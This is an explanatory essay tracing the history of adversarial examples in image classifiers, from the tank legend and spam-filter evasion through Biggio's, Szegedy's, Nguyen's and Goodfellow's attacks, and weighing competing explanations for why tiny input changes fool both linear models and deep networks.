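The tank story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had stood up after a talk on detecting tanks and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63, but Kanal remembered the method working well. Their preprocessing also removed overall brightness, so their system probably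 couldn't have made the mistake in the story.

Even if the tank story were true, it would describe a misleading cue in the training data, the same problem Torralba and Efros raised when they worried that a classifier would recognize boats by the water. The network in the story fails on ordinary new photographs that nobody has tampered with. Other kinds of classifiers can have this problem too. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a real example from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a system using Fisher vectors recognized horses by a copyright watermark. The convolutional network they compared it with used the horse itself, though it may have used the sky to recognize airplanes.

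Dreyfus and Dreyfus also made a less noticed argument, that a network has so many adjustable parameters that two networks could agree on every training example and differ completely on new inputs, depending on details such as their starting weights. They saw little reason to trust any one network's answer to a new case. This criticism of accurate networks is more specific than calling them black boxes. But it suggests that different networks will make different mistakes, and researchers were surprised in 2013 by how often different networks made the same ones.

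### How close did each come?

| Work | Accurate model? | Invisible change? | Deliberate search? | Success against other models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linden and Kindermann | Works on any continuous network | No limit on the change | Yes | No |
| Bromley and Denker | Digit reader | No, meaningless input | No | No |
| Drucker and Le Cun | Character reader | Small changes, but not tested | No | No |
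| Dalvi and colleagues | Caught 80% of spam | No, up to 20 added words | Yes | No |
| Lowd and Meek | Hard to say, since some test labels were wrong | No, visible words | Yes | Partly |
| Tank story | Only on pictures from the same days | No change at all | No | No |

The spam researchers came closest. They considered an adversary, had a way to measure the size of a change, and had evidence that a more accurate classifier could be easier to fool. Drucker and LeCun had the idea that small changes to an input shouldn't matter, but they didn't look for small changes that would cause errors. Nobody combined these ideas to search for the smallest change that would make a good image classifier fail.

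The spam results also gave no particular reason to distrust neural networks. According to Biggio and Roli, security researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and the idea that nonlinear classifiers would be safer was becoming popular. A vision researcher who followed that work would have worried first about the linear SVM at the end of the hand-designed pipeline.

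## What did the experiments of 2013 and 2014 find?

In September 2013, three months before the better-known experiments on deep networks, the security researchers Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. It described an attack on a linear SVM that classified images. Earlier attacks on spam filters had mostly targeted linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues wanted a method that would also work on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, so they developed one that used the gradient.

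### An attack by gradient

Their classifiers give each input x a score g(x) and flag it as malicious if the score is positive. The attack starts from a malicious input x⁰ and tries to

minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the most the attacker will accept. As in Linden and Kindermann's inversion, the program moves the input downhill in small steps, but it pulls the input back if it goes past the limit. It doesn't stop as soon as the score turns negative. A defender could catch an input that barely gets through by moving the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest score they could reach within the limit.

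Their demonstration used a linear SVM trained on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s. The attack could change the brightness by a total of 5,000 steps across the 784 pixels, each with a range of 255 steps. It turned a 3 that the SVM had classified correctly into an image that the SVM classified as a 7. The image looked only slightly like a 7, but the changes were easy to see. Biggio and colleagues called this a toy example, illustrated it with a single digit, and gave no success rate.

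Their main experiment tested malware detectors for PDF files. They represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords and trained the detectors on 500 files, some malicious and some harmless. The attack could add keywords but not remove them, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear SVM. An SVM with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade.

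The neural networks seemed much harder to fool, but Biggio and colleagues realized that this was partly a weakness of the attack. The networks' scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the program stopped after a few steps. They then added a term that pulled each malicious file toward known harmless ones, which let the attack continue. Later researchers called such false robustness *gradient masking*. It makes any claim that a classifier resisted an attack harder to interpret.

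They also ran the attack without using the detector's weights. They trained a substitute of the same type on 100 files labeled by the real detector, then designed their changes to fool the substitute. These changes fooled the real detector only slightly less often than changes designed using its weights.

### The smallest change that fools AlexNet

Christian Szegedy of Google and his coauthors wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, according to Biggio and Roli, so they looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a different category. They were not thinking about security. They expected to see changes in the background or in the object itself, but the altered images looked almost exactly like the originals.

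Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this together with a finding about opacity. Researchers often interpreted a network by picking one of its units and checking what the images that activated it most had in common. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with random mixtures of units and found equally convincing themes, which suggested that individual units had no special meaning. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he pointed out that people are very good at finding a theme in any random collection, which weakens both the old method and the criticism of it.

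The search for small changes begins with an image x, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l chosen in advance. If f(x) is the label the network gives to x, the problem is to find the perturbation r that will

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition keeps every pixel within its normal range, so the result is still a valid image.

This is hard to solve exactly. The label changes abruptly, so it gives the program no sign that it is getting closer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the network's error, calculated as if l were the right answer, and solved

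minimize c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c sets how heavily the program penalizes changes to the image. If c is too high, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The program tries several values to find one where the perturbation is just big enough to change the label. For each value, it uses *box-constrained L-BFGS*, a standard optimization method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves and keeps every variable within fixed limits. Back-propagation computes the gradients.

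For a simple linear classifier, this procedure finds the smallest perturbation because the error is convex in the pixels. For a neural network, it may find one that is larger than necessary, so the sizes reported for networks are upper limits on the size needed.

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on AlexNet, the design that had won the 2012 contest. They chose the photographs at random and did not select the best results for display. The network labeled every altered photograph they displayed an ostrich, including one of a school bus. Over 64 photographs, the average perturbation had a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0–255 scale (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 44 decibels). By RMS size, it was only slightly larger than the random noise of up to 0.01 per pixel that Lowe had added to images to test SIFT.

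Szegedy and colleagues also fooled a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from roughly 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on the network's final features to detect cars, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier failed to detect them. They reported finding such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied.

### The linear classifiers in the same paper

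Most of the paper's numbers come from MNIST, including those for three linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers and work directly on the pixels. The three differ only in the strength, λ, of their *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training.

Szegedy and colleagues compared them with two small neural networks and an *autoencoder*. The autoencoder is a layer of 400 units that had learned, without labels, to reproduce its input, and a linear classifier then worked from its output. This table gives the average RMS change that brought each model's accuracy on the training images down to zero:

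| Model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder and linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear classifier with the weakest penalty falls between the two networks in how easily it could be fooled, so the hidden layers made almost no difference on this test. They did cut the error by more than three quarters. A stronger penalty made the linear classifiers harder to fool but less accurate. Fooling the one with λ = 1 took more than twice as large a change as fooling the networks, but that classifier got one in five unaltered digits wrong.

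The comparison may slightly overstate the networks' robustness, because the search finds the true minimum distortion for the linear models but possibly not for the others. The autoencoder was the most robust of the accurate models. Its design is also the closest to a hand-designed system, since it learns features without labels and then applies a linear classifier. But this is one model on one easy dataset, and its features came from raw pixels, not from SIFT or HOG.

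So the founding 2013 paper already contained evidence against shallow models, but readers tended to overlook it. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had led or worked on that paper, complained that people often saw the results as a flaw specific to deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Shalizi suggested in his slides that someone should try the attack on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had already fooled one with a similar attack.

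The changes to the digits were also much easier to see than the changes to the photographs. An RMS of 0.06 is about 15 steps out of 255, visible as faint mottling on the plain background of an MNIST digit, but the digit remains easy to read. The difference is partly because the photographs have more pixels. If Szegedy and colleagues measured the AlexNet perturbations on the network's 224 × 224 color input, their average L2 norm was about 2.5, compared with 1.7 for the weakly penalized linear classifier on MNIST. The total change to the photographs was larger, but it was spread over about 150,000 values instead of 784.

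Random noise was far less effective than deliberate changes at causing errors. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) to images of digits. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, the full brightness range, and made the digits hard even for people to read, but a model still got 51% of them right. Accuracy was zero on digits altered on purpose, with changes about one-sixteenth as large.

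### Do the same images fool other models?

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each model had its own weak points by giving the images made to fool one MNIST model to the others. If the weak points differed, an attacker would need access to the exact model, and running two models side by side would catch many of the mistakes.

Error rates varied widely when images made for one model were shown to another. The network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the network with layers of 200 units, although it made no errors on the unaltered training digits. The weakly penalized linear classifier misclassified 38.2% of the same images, compared with 6.7% normally. But the networks misclassified only 2% and 3.9% of the images made for that linear classifier, and the autoencoder misclassified only 2.7% of those made for the larger network.

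The images made for the linear classifier with the strongest penalty transferred best. The two networks misclassified 48.1% and 47% of them, and the autoencoder misclassified 34.4%. These images also had the largest perturbations, at 0.14, which probably helped them transfer. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because random noise more than twice as large caused the networks to misclassify only about 5% of images.

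All of these models had learned from the same 60,000 digits, so they might have picked up the same quirks of that set. Szegedy and colleagues next split the training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456. For each network, they altered the separate test digits until it got all of them wrong, then tested the other two networks on the altered digits. Finally, they enlarged every perturbation to an RMS of 0.1 and repeated the test.

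| Test digits | A's error | B's error | C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered to fool A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B (0.059) | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| With random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged (0.1) | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, enlarged (0.1) | 96% | 100% | 22% |
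| Altered to fool C, enlarged (0.1) | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| With random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly between networks trained on different digits. They raised the error from about 2% to between 5% and 8%, well above the effect of random noise of the same size. When the perturbations were made about two thirds larger, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while equally large random noise left it below 3%. A perturbation just large enough to fool one network seems to point in a direction that also causes errors in the others, but to be too small to fool them most of the time.

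Sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design. A and B had different layers but had learned from the same digits, and the enlarged perturbations passed between them almost perfectly. A and C were identical in design, and the figures were 43% and 27%. Even so, the mistakes clearly weren't just a product of the particular training digits. This counts against the argument by Dreyfus and Dreyfus that networks trained on the same examples might disagree completely on new inputs. (It doesn't show that the networks gave the same wrong answer, because the table counts any error.)

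None of these MNIST models was convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues said they had no convolutional results on MNIST yet, but expected similar behavior because of what they had seen with AlexNet. However, they published no transfer figures for AlexNet. The 2013 evidence of transfer came from small models trained on digits, while the evidence of imperceptible changes came from large networks trained on photographs.

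They also tried training on the altered images, an early form of adversarial training. A network with two layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also altered the signals inside the network and trained the layers above on them. Shalizi wondered whether the training had removed the adversarial examples or only moved them elsewhere. The error rates can't show which happened, because they were measured on ordinary test digits.

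### Who was first?

Biggio and colleagues published first, in 2013. They had already fooled neural networks by following the gradient, but those networks classified PDF files. The only image classifier they attacked was a linear SVM. Biggio and Roli later described the 2013 paper as containing the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the target in that paper is a linear SVM. The first adversarial image in this dispute therefore fooled the kind of classifier the skeptics preferred, although that classifier worked on raw pixels and the changes to the image were visible.

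Biggio and Roli also claim the first transfer experiment. They have a good case, since their substitute detectors came before Szegedy's tables. However, their substitutes were always the same type of classifier as the target, while Szegedy and colleagues varied the design as well as the training data. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues also trained the substitute on the target's labels, though they reported similar results with the true ones.

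In an interview with Scale AI, Szegedy said that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011, set them aside for almost two years, and was "too lazy" to publish them. He and his manager had discussed a paper called *Blind Spots in Neural Networks*. If he remembers correctly, he had seen the problem before AlexNet won over the vision community. But this is his own account, given years later, and the first version of *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* is dated 21 December 2013.

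In his 2016 timeline, Goodfellow credited Biggio with fooling neural networks and Szegedy with fooling ImageNet classifiers with imperceptible changes. That division of credit seems fair. Biggio and Roli call the two papers a "parallel discovery" from different premises, but they object to accounts that date the field's start to 2014, because security researchers had been attacking classifiers for a decade by then.

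Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples" and say the newer work is distinguished by requiring the change to be as small as possible. Biggio and Roli consider this requirement a mistake in security research, since a real attacker would rather have a confident error than a tiny change. They're right about attackers, but the size of the change is essential for judging whether a network sees what people see. It is understandable for a program to misread a badly smudged digit, but not to call a school bus an ostrich when the photograph looks untouched.

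The small changes were also what drew attention. Goodfellow (2018) dates the deep learning community's interest in such mistakes to Szegedy's result. In 2024 the ICLR conference named Szegedy's paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which considered papers from 2013 and 2014.

### Confident labels for meaningless images

A second kind of mistake became well known in December 2014, and people often confuse it with the first. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that look like static or abstract patterns but that networks labeled as familiar objects with up to 99.99% confidence. These images are not slightly altered photographs, and most don't show any object at all.

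Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images by trial and error. It keeps the best image found so far for each category. At each step, it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs it through the network. The new image replaces the current best in any category where it gets a higher confidence score. The algorithm needs only these scores, not the network's gradient.

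Nguyen and colleagues produced two kinds of images. For the first, the algorithm started with random pixels and altered each one independently, which gives something like television static. For the second, it evolved small programs that calculate each pixel's color from its position, which gives patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already used programs of this type to draw recognizable pictures on a website called PicBreeder, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their results would be recognizable too.

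The target on MNIST was a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.94%. In fewer than 50 generations, both methods produced images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence, none of which looked like handwriting. To see whether a larger training set would prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories had an image that scored 99% or more. The regular patterns worked much better, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is about as confident as the network was on real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also got 99.99% confidence by following the gradient, as Szegedy had done, but they started from an almost blank image.

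Some of the "unrecognizable" images share features with the objects named in their labels. The one labeled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Few people would guess these labels, but many could see the connection once told. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence usually fell a little. This suggests that the network was adding up local details, largely regardless of whether they formed a whole object.

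The patterns transferred between convolutional networks, which the 2013 paper had not tested. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the patterns made for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a newer and more accurate design, gave the same label to 20.7% of the patterns made for GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those made for AlexNet. Chance agreement would be far lower with 1,000 categories.

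Nguyen and colleagues then added a category for fooling images and retrained the networks. This did not help on MNIST, where even after 15 rounds the algorithm could still find new images that the latest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling category, so some of this improvement probably came from learning to spot the drawing method.

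In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow distinguished the two problems by their correct answers. A network should still classify a slightly altered school bus as a school bus, but it should have low confidence in every category when shown static, which belongs to none of them. Training a network to reject meaningless images, as Bromley and Denker had done, could help with static but not with the altered bus. Likewise, a classifier could be unaffected by any tiny change to a photograph and still label static a lion with high confidence.

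Nguyen and colleagues tested only neural networks. Shalizi thought any method that uses many features might have the same weakness, and said it would be straightforward to try the experiment on an ordinary support vector machine.

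## Why can a tiny change alter the answer, and is depth to blame?

If tiny changes fool neural networks because the networks are deep, or because nobody can follow what they compute, then the skeptics had good reason to prefer something simpler. But if linear classifiers have the same weakness for the same reason, the skeptics' own systems would be vulnerable too, since nearly all of them ended in a linear SVM.

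Researchers still disagree about why a tiny change can alter the answer, but the case for blaming depth is weak. Most of the proposed explanations apply equally well to a single weighted sum of pixels, and some of the clearest demonstrations use entirely linear models.

### Rare pockets in a complicated function

The first explanation pointed toward depth. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the space of possible images. The pockets are so rare that random changes to a photograph almost never land in one, but so widespread that almost every photograph is near one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

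Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this comparison into a classifier. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. A number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier scores 100% on any random test. Yet every number it classifies correctly has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. A classifier can therefore be both highly accurate and extremely fragile. But Tanay and Griffin asked why training would produce such a strange rule, and the pocket hypothesis provided no real explanation beyond the fact that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

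Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much a change could grow on its way through AlexNet. For each layer k they looked for a number Lₖ, called a *Lipschitz constant*, such that for any input x and any change r

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ ‖r‖

where φₖ(x) is the layer's output. In words, the output never changes by more than Lₖ times the change in the input. Setting negative responses to zero can't enlarge a difference, and neither can keeping the largest response in a neighborhood, so the bound comes from the weights. For AlexNet's eight layers the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The bound for a chain of layers is the product of the individual bounds, which here is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's contrast normalization.

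Every extra layer multiplies the total, but the total is only an upper limit, so it isn't a strong argument against depth. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged. A change grows by the full product only if, at every layer, it lies in the direction that layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds don't prove that a network has adversarial examples, though small enough bounds would guarantee that it has none.

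A linear classifier also has a Lipschitz constant, the length of its weight vector, and changing the input in the direction of the weights always changes the score by the most that constant allows. A tiny change can therefore alter the answer even with one layer, if the weights are large compared with the gap between the scores.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the pockets. They moved an image of a 4 steadily further in one adversarial direction and recorded the network's scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. Pockets also don't explain transfer, because two networks with different weights should rarely share errors that occur only at very precise locations.

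### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks were vulnerable because they were too linear. Take a linear classifier with weights w, and add a perturbation η to the image. The score changes by

w · η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker can choose each term separately, and the most that term i can add is ε|wᵢ|, which happens when ηᵢ = ε and wᵢ is positive, or ηᵢ = −ε and wᵢ is negative. The largest possible shift is therefore

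ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift, although no single pixel changes any more than before.

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let ε be 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. The worst perturbation shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, so the shift's standard deviation is only √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. The worst shift is 388 times this standard deviation, though both perturbations change every value by the same amount.

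Whether 5.9 is a lot depends on the scale of the scores. In logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 can turn 95% confidence that the picture shows a bicycle into 95% confidence that it doesn't. Random changes would have to exceed the full range of brightness for their typical effect to be that large.

None of this requires a hidden layer. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, deep networks have the same problem because their designers made them nearly linear so that they would be easier to train. For example, setting negative responses to zero leaves a function made of linear pieces.

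They used this idea to build a much faster attack, the *fast gradient sign method*:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the network's error on image x with correct label y, θ stands for the weights, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The program runs back-propagation once, keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and changes each pixel by ε in the direction of its sign. This gives exactly the worst perturbation for logistic regression, but only an approximation for a network, because it treats the error as linear near the image. It still fooled GoogLeNet on an ImageNet photograph with an ε of 0.007, too small a change to see.

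On MNIST they used a much larger ε of 0.25. They compared a softmax classifier (the multi-category version of logistic regression, with no hidden layers) with a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. They also tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the image with stored templates and loses confidence quickly as the image moves away from them. In a separate test, they gave all three models random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%.

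| Model | Error on altered digits | Average confidence | Error on pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% (on mistakes) | 0% |

The shallow linear model got more of the altered digits wrong than the maxout network did, though with less confidence, so removing the hidden layers doesn't remove the problem. On the simpler task of telling 3s from 7s, the same attack raised the error of logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%. The linear models' higher error doesn't show that the network was safer, because the attack suits linear models best and probably understates how easily a network can be fooled.

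Shalizi suggested that shallow models would also give confident labels to meaningless images. The last column shows that they do, though the maxout network did so far more often. Some of that gap came from the output layer. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the maxout network's error on noise fell to 68%.

The RBF network was wrong on more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence in those answers was close to zero, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. But templates don't tolerate much variation in the image, so these networks generalize poorly, and deeper versions were hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." This fits badly with the complaint that networks were too hard to train. On this view, the ease of training that skeptics valued in linear classifiers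 comes from the same property that makes those classifiers easy to fool.

The linear explanation also accounts for some of the transfer between models. If a deep network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, the two should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep maxout network, then tested them on a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. An attack on an average of twelve networks still succeeded 91.1% of the time, although averaging should have helped if each network had its own weaknesses.

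"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also calls the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" because linear models are more limited. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't be flat around each training image and still differ between a 3 and a 7. A network with even one large hidden layer can represent a function that does both. Ordinary training doesn't favor such a function, but adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. So on this account, depth doesn't cause the problem, and at least one hidden layer is needed to fix it.

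### Linear classifiers that can't be fooled, and some that can

Tanay and Griffin were not convinced. They pointed out that adding pixels to an image increases its ordinary score as well as the shift an attacker can cause. If both grow in proportion, the extra pixels don't help the attacker. In the example above, a shift of 5.9 wouldn't change the answer if bicycles typically score 500.

To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by about 51, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size.

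They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In every image, the left half was random noise and the right half was either all black or all white. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving a black image toward the white category turns its right half gray and then white, so a person would change their answer by the time the SVM does. Since a linear model can be robust even in 10,000 dimensions, linearity alone can't explain adversarial examples.

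Their own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary between categories. Photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Within that part, the boundary has to separate the categories, but outside it the boundary can run anywhere. Imagine two features, where x₁ distinguishes the categories and x₂ is always zero in real images, and a classifier with the score

x₁ + k x₂

Changing k doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect the distance from an image to the boundary, which is |x₁|/√(1 + k²). With k = 100, the boundary is about 100 times closer than with k = 0. An attacker only has to change x₂, which never varies in ordinary photographs. The effect is almost as strong if x₂ varies a little. In a case Tanay and Griffin worked out, where the variance of x₂ is a millionth of that of x₁, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 changes only 0.2% of the answers.

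In practice, they found, the penalty on large weights determines how far a linear SVM tilts. They measured the tilt as the angle between the SVM's weights and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, the direction that makes a classifier hardest to fool by their measure. The angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest of seven penalties and reached 83 degrees under weak ones. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. With weaker penalties, the SVM overfitted, and the perturbations that fooled it became smaller and looked like random noise, much as they do for GoogLeNet.

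They suspected that deep networks also overfit in this way. If so, the skeptics' worry about overfitting would deserve more credit than it has had, although the networks would not show the usual sign of overfitting, a poor score on new photographs.

One of their results is worse for hand-designed systems, because it shows that standard preprocessing can make a classifier easier to fool. A penalty on the weights kept the boundary from tilting only when the SVM worked directly on pixels. When they first rescaled each pixel to have the same variance, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle rose to about 85 degrees. Pixels near the border of the image, which are almost always black, now had a huge influence, so an attacker could change the answer without touching the digit. Whitening, another standard preprocessing step, made the classifier so sensitive that a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could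 alter its answer, though that was partly due to rounding errors.

Every SVM in the 2012 ImageNet systems applied its penalty to processed features such as SIFT, not raw pixels. SIFT and HOG also even out contrast, which can amplify faint edges in an almost blank area. Tanay and Griffin didn't test either method, but their results give no reason to expect an SVM's usual safeguards to protect a system that uses SIFT or HOG.

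### Does any classifier escape?

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that high-dimensional spaces cause the problem, whatever the classifier. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), for data spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies very close to its equator, whichever point you choose as the pole. A region that covers even 1% of the surface is therefore close to nearly every other point on it.

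On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, for example, two random points are about 1.4 apart. If a classifier gets 1% of the points wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.006. The error rate is the only property of the classifier that affects this bound, so the same bound applies to a network and to a classifier that computes SIFT features first.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended this kind of argument to images, which fill a cube because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Their theorem covers even a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered images. For a category to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby is at least

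1 − U e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where n is the number of pixel values, γ is the mean square change, and U is the highest density that the category's images reach anywhere in the cube. If the images are spread evenly, U is 1. With 150,528 values and a root-mean-square change of 1/255, the probability is then over 99.99%.

But photographs are far from evenly spread. In this example the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 14,000, and real photographs are so concentrated that their U must be vastly higher. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this using the same photographs at different resolutions. As the resolution rose, each category occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, so the theorem's main assumption became less realistic. Yet the attacks got easier on every type of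 network they tested.

This seems to conflict with the result for enlarged digits, which were no easier to attack. One possible reason is that enlarging a small digit adds pixels but no detail, while a photograph at higher resolution contains more fine detail for a classifier to use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks, not SVMs, and left open whether geometry or the design of the networks is responsible.

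The mathematical textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning and doubts that it alone explains practical adversarial examples. The fact that people can train reasonably robust networks on ordinary datasets supports that judgment, since it shows that geometry doesn't rule out such robustness there. If geometry is part of the cause, though, hand-designed systems are no better off than networks.

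### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to the images themselves. They argued that images contain faint patterns that do predict the right label, and that classifiers learn them because training rewards anything that improves accuracy. People don't notice these patterns, so they don't see a change that reverses them.

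They considered two categories of images, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and defined a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. A feature is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust.

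Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They slightly altered each training photograph so that a standard network put it in a different category, then changed its label to match the network's mistake. The root-mean-square change was at most about 0.009. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

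| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each category always moved to the same wrong one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. In that version, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer. A network that learned only from visible shapes would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network scored 43.7%, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like. (In the random version, a little of the accuracy can come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened.)

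This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting, because quirks of one training set wouldn't help a new network classify new photographs. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since different models trained on similar photographs will find many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tried five network designs and found that those that learned most from the mislabeled pictures were also the easiest to fool with images made for the original network.

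They then did the reverse, using an adversarially trained network to build a training set that mostly lacked the faint patterns. A network trained normally on this set was 85.4% accurate on normal photographs and 48.2% accurate under an attack that reduced a standard network to 4.5%. They concluded that the weakness doesn't come from a particular type of model. However, they trained only neural networks, so for SVMs this is an untested prediction.

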